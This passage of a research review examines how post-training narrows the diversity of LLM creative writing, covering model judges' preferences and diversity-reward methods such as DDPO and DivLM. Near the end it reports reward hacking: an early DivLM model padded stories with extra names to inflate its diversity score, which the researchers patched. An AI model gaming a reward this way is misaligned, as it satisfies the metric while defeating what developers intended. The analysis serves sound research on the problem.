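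People may well recognise a familiar plot however it is worded, and their preference for it could then be much stronger than this calculation suggests. To find out, researchers would need to ask raters to compare equally well-written stories, some with common plots and some with uncommon ones.

### What happened to poems during training

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the diversity of poems through the training of Tulu 3 70B, one of the model families that Shypula and colleagues tested on stories. The models continued poems from their opening lines, and the score was the mean embedding distance between poems with the same opening, as a percentage. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

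SFT accounted for about 70% of the total fall in diversity, without any training on preference pairs. DPO then halved the diversity that remained, as the typicality argument predicts. Some of the base model's extra diversity may also come from rambling poems. SFT doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can be more or less varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring their variety closer to the data's in both cases.

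Zhang and colleagues then changed only the prompt. Using a method they call *verbalized sampling*, they asked the model for five responses at once, each with an estimate of its probability. With this prompt, the diversity of the Tulu poems stayed at around 30% through all the later training stages. Preference tuning had evidently made varied poems rare without removing the model's ability to write them.

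Readers also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Newer models' scores rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. Asking for five stories without probabilities scored 2.76, so requesting probabilities seems to matter for stories.

This recovery doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the loss, because any training that made common poems more probable but left the model able to write others could produce the same result.

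### Do model judges favour predictable text?

If a language model replaces human raters as the judge, its preferences may come from its own training. In UltraFeedback, one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, GPT-4 provided the labels, and the preferred answers also tended to be the more probable ones.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) describes two studies in which model judges favoured predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and colleagues, 2024) found that model judges score text higher than human raters do when the judge finds the text easy to predict, whoever wrote it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found that a judge of creative writing preferred a typical AI style to the less predictable style of human stories.

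Both studies tested finished models, so they can't show whether post-training produced the preference. The comparison with human raters suggests that a model judge could add to any bias people already have. Comparing AI and human styles is a less specific test of whether judges prefer predictability, because the styles differ in many other ways. In the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, for example, model stories were also longer and more elaborate, and model judges preferred those qualities too.

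### Following writers and judges through training

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training changes a model's writing and its judgments together. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both have a base model and checkpoints after SFT and DPO. OLMo-2 also has a checkpoint after a final reinforcement-learning stage. Zephyr's base model is Mistral 7B.

Each of the seven checkpoints wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, at a temperature of 1. The researchers measured how predictable each story was by its average surprise per token. They used natural logarithms, so the unit is the *nat*, which equals about 1.44 bits. One of the measurements used the base model of the other family, which had no training in common with the writer:

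| Writer | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.915 nats | 2.105 nats |
| After SFT | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower |
| After DPO | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower |
| Final stage | 7.7% lower | (same as DPO) |

The stories at every trained stage were more predictable than the base model's, but the whole increase came at SFT. After DPO, they were very slightly less predictable to the other family's base model. This fits poorly with the typicality argument, under which preference tuning should make stories even more predictable to a base model. It doesn't refute the argument, which concerns the model that DPO started from and also allows real quality to have the opposite effect.

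A second measurement compared each story's surprise under the family's final model with its surprise under the family's base model. If post-training had given a family its own way of writing, the final model should predict stories from later training stages better than the base model. For OLMo-2's base stories, surprise was 0.434 nats higher under the final model than under the base model. It was 0.121 lower for the SFT stories and 0.567 lower for the DPO stories. The stages came in the same order for Zephyr and for each of the ten prompts in both families.

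Some of that is a general assistant style, since the other family's trained model also predicted the later stories better. The results for the first and last stages are also biased, because a model predicts its own outputs well. The OLMo-2 stories from after SFT and DPO avoid this problem, because neither scoring model generated them.

The researchers scored each story's predictability separately but didn't measure diversity, which depends on how much the stories resemble each other. Fifty stories in plain, predictable prose could still have fifty different plots.

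### How the judges changed

To test the checkpoints as judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each one 200 pairs of stories by the other model family. The stories in each pair had the same prompt but came from different training stages. After the stories came the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response", and the researchers recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders of the stories. A second version replaced "creative" with "better", which accidentally produced the phrase "more better".

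They then estimated how far a judge's choice depended on predictability:

*p* = *a* + *b* × (difference in surprise) + *c* × (difference in log length)

Here *p* is the probability of choosing the first story. A negative *b* means that the judge favours the more predictable one.

A base model may not be able to judge stories at all, so the researchers also tested each judge's competence on 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story was intact and the other had the same words in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time.

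| Judge | *b* for "better" | Chose the intact story for "better" | Chose the intact story for "creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

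Every judge passed when asked which story is better, so these values of *b* are the most trustworthy. For OLMo-2's judges, *b* moved only slightly towards predictable stories, from −0.057 to −0.069. The two stories in a typical pair differed by 0.40 nats per token, so this change raises the probability of choosing the more predictable one by half a percentage point. For Zephyr's judges, *b* moved towards less predictable stories.

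With only ten prompts, a larger change is still possible. The 95% upper bound on any shift towards the predictable story is 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differ most. The OLMo-2 base judge's preference was only about 2.5 points, so post-training could have doubled it.

The word "creative" caused a much larger problem. Both base models passed the check, but every trained judge failed it. Most of the trained judges tended to answer "A" whichever story came first, but Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this judge treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

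Tests on the two SFT judges checked whether the wording or the format caused the problem. Neither adding the chat template nor correcting "more better" to "better" fixed it. A developer who used one of these models to reward creativity could therefore end up rewarding nonsense, or whichever story came first.

After training, judges in both families also favoured longer stories more strongly when asked which of two stories was more creative, and their choices depended more on the order of the stories. None of the judges could reliably tell when a story answered a different prompt.

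### Level and change are different questions

The study's main result is about how much the judges' preferences changed during post-training. A judge that had favoured predictable stories since its initial training would still narrow the writing of a model optimised for its scores, even if post-training hadn't changed that preference. The results therefore don't contradict Wataoka or Tutone and their colleagues, who found preferences in finished judges.

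When asked which story was better, all of OLMo-2's judges favoured predictable stories and all of Zephyr's slightly favoured less predictable ones, but only the OLMo-2 base model's preference was clearly different from zero. The judges are also small models, and neither family's DPO training used preferences from its own judges.

The story from the later training stage was usually also the more predictable one in its pair, so a judge that favoured later stories for their quality would appear to favour predictability. When the researchers adjusted for stage in the longer stories, the values of *b* for OLMo-2's DPO and final judges changed from negative to slightly positive. The researchers therefore make no claim about whether the judges favour predictable or unpredictable stories.

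To separate the two explanations, they tried to produce pairs by a single writer, Zephyr's final model, that differed in predictability but not in quality. They used three methods:

- They asked the model for a story to which it would give a probability below 10%. This didn't make the stories any less predictable. The model tended to write melodrama about apocalypses and hidden rooms.
- They raised the temperature to 1.3. Surprise rose by 0.77 nats per token, but some of the stories stopped making sense. In one, a river "hasn't existed for centuries" a line after it appears on the narrator's map.
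- They picked the more and less predictable stories from among ordinary outputs. The difference was real but smaller, at 0.18 nats, and two of the four less predictable stories they read had serious breaks in logic.

The two researchers read eight of the pairs without knowing which story was which. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs, and also found it more creative in six. No judge model scored these pairs, because too many of the less predictable stories were bad.

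Eight pairs are very few, but they show why a preference for predictable text is hard to interpret. Raters who choose the more predictable answer, including the HelpSteer raters, may be avoiding incoherence.

### Training a model on a story judge's scores

The most direct way to test how optimising for a judge's score affects diversity is to train a story model on those scores and compare the diversity of its stories before and after training. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *Rewarding Creativity* but did not make this comparison.

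Their judge reads two continuations of a story, writes an analysis and chooses one. They trained it partly on more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had compared, and partly on pairs for which several language models chose the same winner whichever continuation came first. On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.1% for a conventional reward model that outputs a single number.

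They used this judge to train a story model with 72 billion parameters. The model wrote several continuations for each prompt, and one of them, chosen at random, became the reference. Each of the others scored +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if it didn't.

Human evaluators compared the trained model's stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained model's stories in 72.4% of comparisons with its SFT version, and the SFT version's in 17.5%. In comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, they preferred the trained model's stories 59.1% of the time and Gemini's 25.4%. They also rated stories for coherence, creativity and engagement.

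These results all concern stories taken one at a time or compared with another model's story. The paper reports rising entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's predictions are, but only for the judge during its training. The paper's win rates would be the same whether the story model wrote eight different continuations for each prompt or eight versions of the same one, provided they were equally good.

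The set-up gives some reason to expect a loss of diversity, because it does not reward a continuation for differing from the others. The judge was also trained only on pairs on which several models agreed, so it may have learned mostly the preferences they share. However, the story model was first trained on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, which may have widened its range. Each prompt also supplied an outline, which already limited how much the plot could vary.

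The training already produces several continuations per prompt, so it would have taken little extra effort to compare those from early and late in the run and see whether they became more alike. Without that comparison, this work is evidence that a story judge can improve stories, but it doesn't show whether the judge makes them more alike.

### Adding variety to the objective

Other researchers have changed what training rewards. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues introduced diversified DPO (DDPO), a version of DPO that gives preference pairs more weight when the text is unusual. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists it with related methods, such as one that picks good but rare responses for the preference pairs and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

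Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, compared DDPO with their own method, DivLM, which rewards variety across a group of stories. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and trained it in two phases:

1. They trained the base model further on passages from 150 books. This weakened its ability to follow instructions, so they took the difference between the parameters of Meta's assistant and those of the base model, and added 60% of that difference back.
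2. They used reinforcement learning on 3,000 prompts from WritingPrompts. The model wrote ten stories per prompt, and a language model labelled each story's genre (one of nine), style (descriptive, action or dialogue) and tone (humorous, sombre or neutral), and listed its names.

A story could earn a diversity reward only if it passed at least two of three checks: that it followed the prompt, was complete and contained no comments to the user. The reward was the average of four scores. The scores for genre, style and tone were highest when the ten stories were spread evenly over the categories. With three tones, the ideal split is four, three and three. If eight stories were sombre, one humorous and one neutral, each sombre story would score 0.33 for tone, and the other two would each score 0.67.

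The score for names was:

(1 − the average over the story's names of (*g* − 1)/9)^5

Here *g* is how many of the ten stories contain the name. Suppose a story contains the names Elias, which also appears in three other stories, and Mara, which appears in no others. Elias contributes 3/9 and Mara 0, so the average is 1/6 and the score is 0.40.

The table gives results for ten stories on each of 100 new prompts. Quality is the average of four checks, including completeness and coherence. Coverage is the average share of the genre, style and tone categories that appear among the ten stories. The last column is the mean embedding distance, measured as half the usual cosine distance.

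| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Quality | Complete stories | Coverage | Diversity reward | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | 0.922 | 72.6% | 0.452 | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| After phase 1 only | 0.742 | 11.1% | 0.557 | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| DDPO | 0.534 | 1.7% | 0.617 | 0.638 | 0.236 |
| DivLM | 0.990 | 98.5% | 0.672 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

Ten stories covered an average of 1.9 genres when Meta's assistant wrote them and 3.4 when DivLM did. Quality also rose, mainly because more of the stories were complete. Gemma 2 9B improved with DivLM too, but by less. Its diversity reward rose from 0.431 to 0.612.

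DDPO raised diversity too, but quality fell sharply. The drop may be due more to the test than to the method. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos ran DDPO themselves and followed its original procedure of first fine-tuning on human stories, using ones from WritingPrompts. Those stories average about 734 words, but the researchers stopped every output at 700 tokens, so a model that had learned to write stories of the usual length would often have been cut off before the end. However, the limit can't easily explain the model's scores for coherence and for avoiding comments to the user, which were also low.

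### Did the stories become more varied, or only the score?

A model trained to raise a diversity score can succeed without writing stories that readers would find more varied. Measures that weren't part of the reward therefore provide the best evidence of a real gain.

The embedding distance between DivLM's stories rose from 42% to 76% of the distance between human stories for the same prompts, even though embedding distance wasn't part of its reward. About half of that gain came from phase 1, which had no reward for diversity. Raising the temperature didn't have the same effect. Meta's assistant reached an embedding distance of only 0.138 at a temperature of 1.2, while DivLM reached 0.215 at 0.8.

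But embedding distance isn't independent of the reward. A horror story and a romance will usually be far apart because of their vocabulary and subject, so a model that varies its genres will raise the distance too. The encoder was all-mpnet-base-v2, which by default cuts off a text after about 300 words, and DivLM's stories averaged 484. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos didn't measure plot. A model could reuse the same homecoming plot for a horror story, a space story and a comedy, with new names each time, and score well on everything in the table.

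Human readers provide a better check, and they noticed more variety in DivLM's stories than in stories from DDPO or DQO, another method that rewards embedding distance. For each of 30 prompts, three people read each set of five stories and rated it from 1 to 5. DivLM scored 3.87 for diversity, DDPO 2.95 and DQO 2.82. For quality, DivLM and DQO both scored about 4.0 and DDPO scored 1.8.

The readers didn't rate Meta's assistant or any human stories, so their scores can't show how much DivLM improved on its starting point or how close its stories came to human ones. DQO may be a rough substitute for the assistant, because its diversity reward was almost the same (0.380 compared with 0.378). Embedding distance can also be misleading. DDPO's stories were much further apart than DQO's (0.236 compared with 0.135), but readers rated the two sets almost equally diverse. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos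 suggest that readers give less credit for variety when the stories are bad.

When the researchers replaced DivLM's diversity reward with embedding distance, the distance rose to 0.230, slightly above DivLM's. The score for genre also rose compared with the model after phase 1. But the stories became more uniform in tone, where the score fell from 0.532 to 0.360, and in style, where it fell from 0.546 to 0.237, lower than the score for Meta's assistant.

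DivLM's own reward had a loophole as well. In an early version, adding new names to a story raised its score for names, because they diluted the effect of any it shared with other stories. The average number of different names in a group of ten stories rose from 28 to 62. The researchers closed the loophole by limiting how many names could count towards the score. The number of different names then fell to 26, and the number that appeared in more than one story fell to 1.5, compared with 4.7 for Meta's assistant.

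Training also tended to shorten the stories, which could have affected several of the measures. The researchers therefore added a penalty that kept the average story length close to the assistant's. They found both problems by checking quantities that the reward didn't include. A model that varied its genres and names but reused one plot would have passed those checks.
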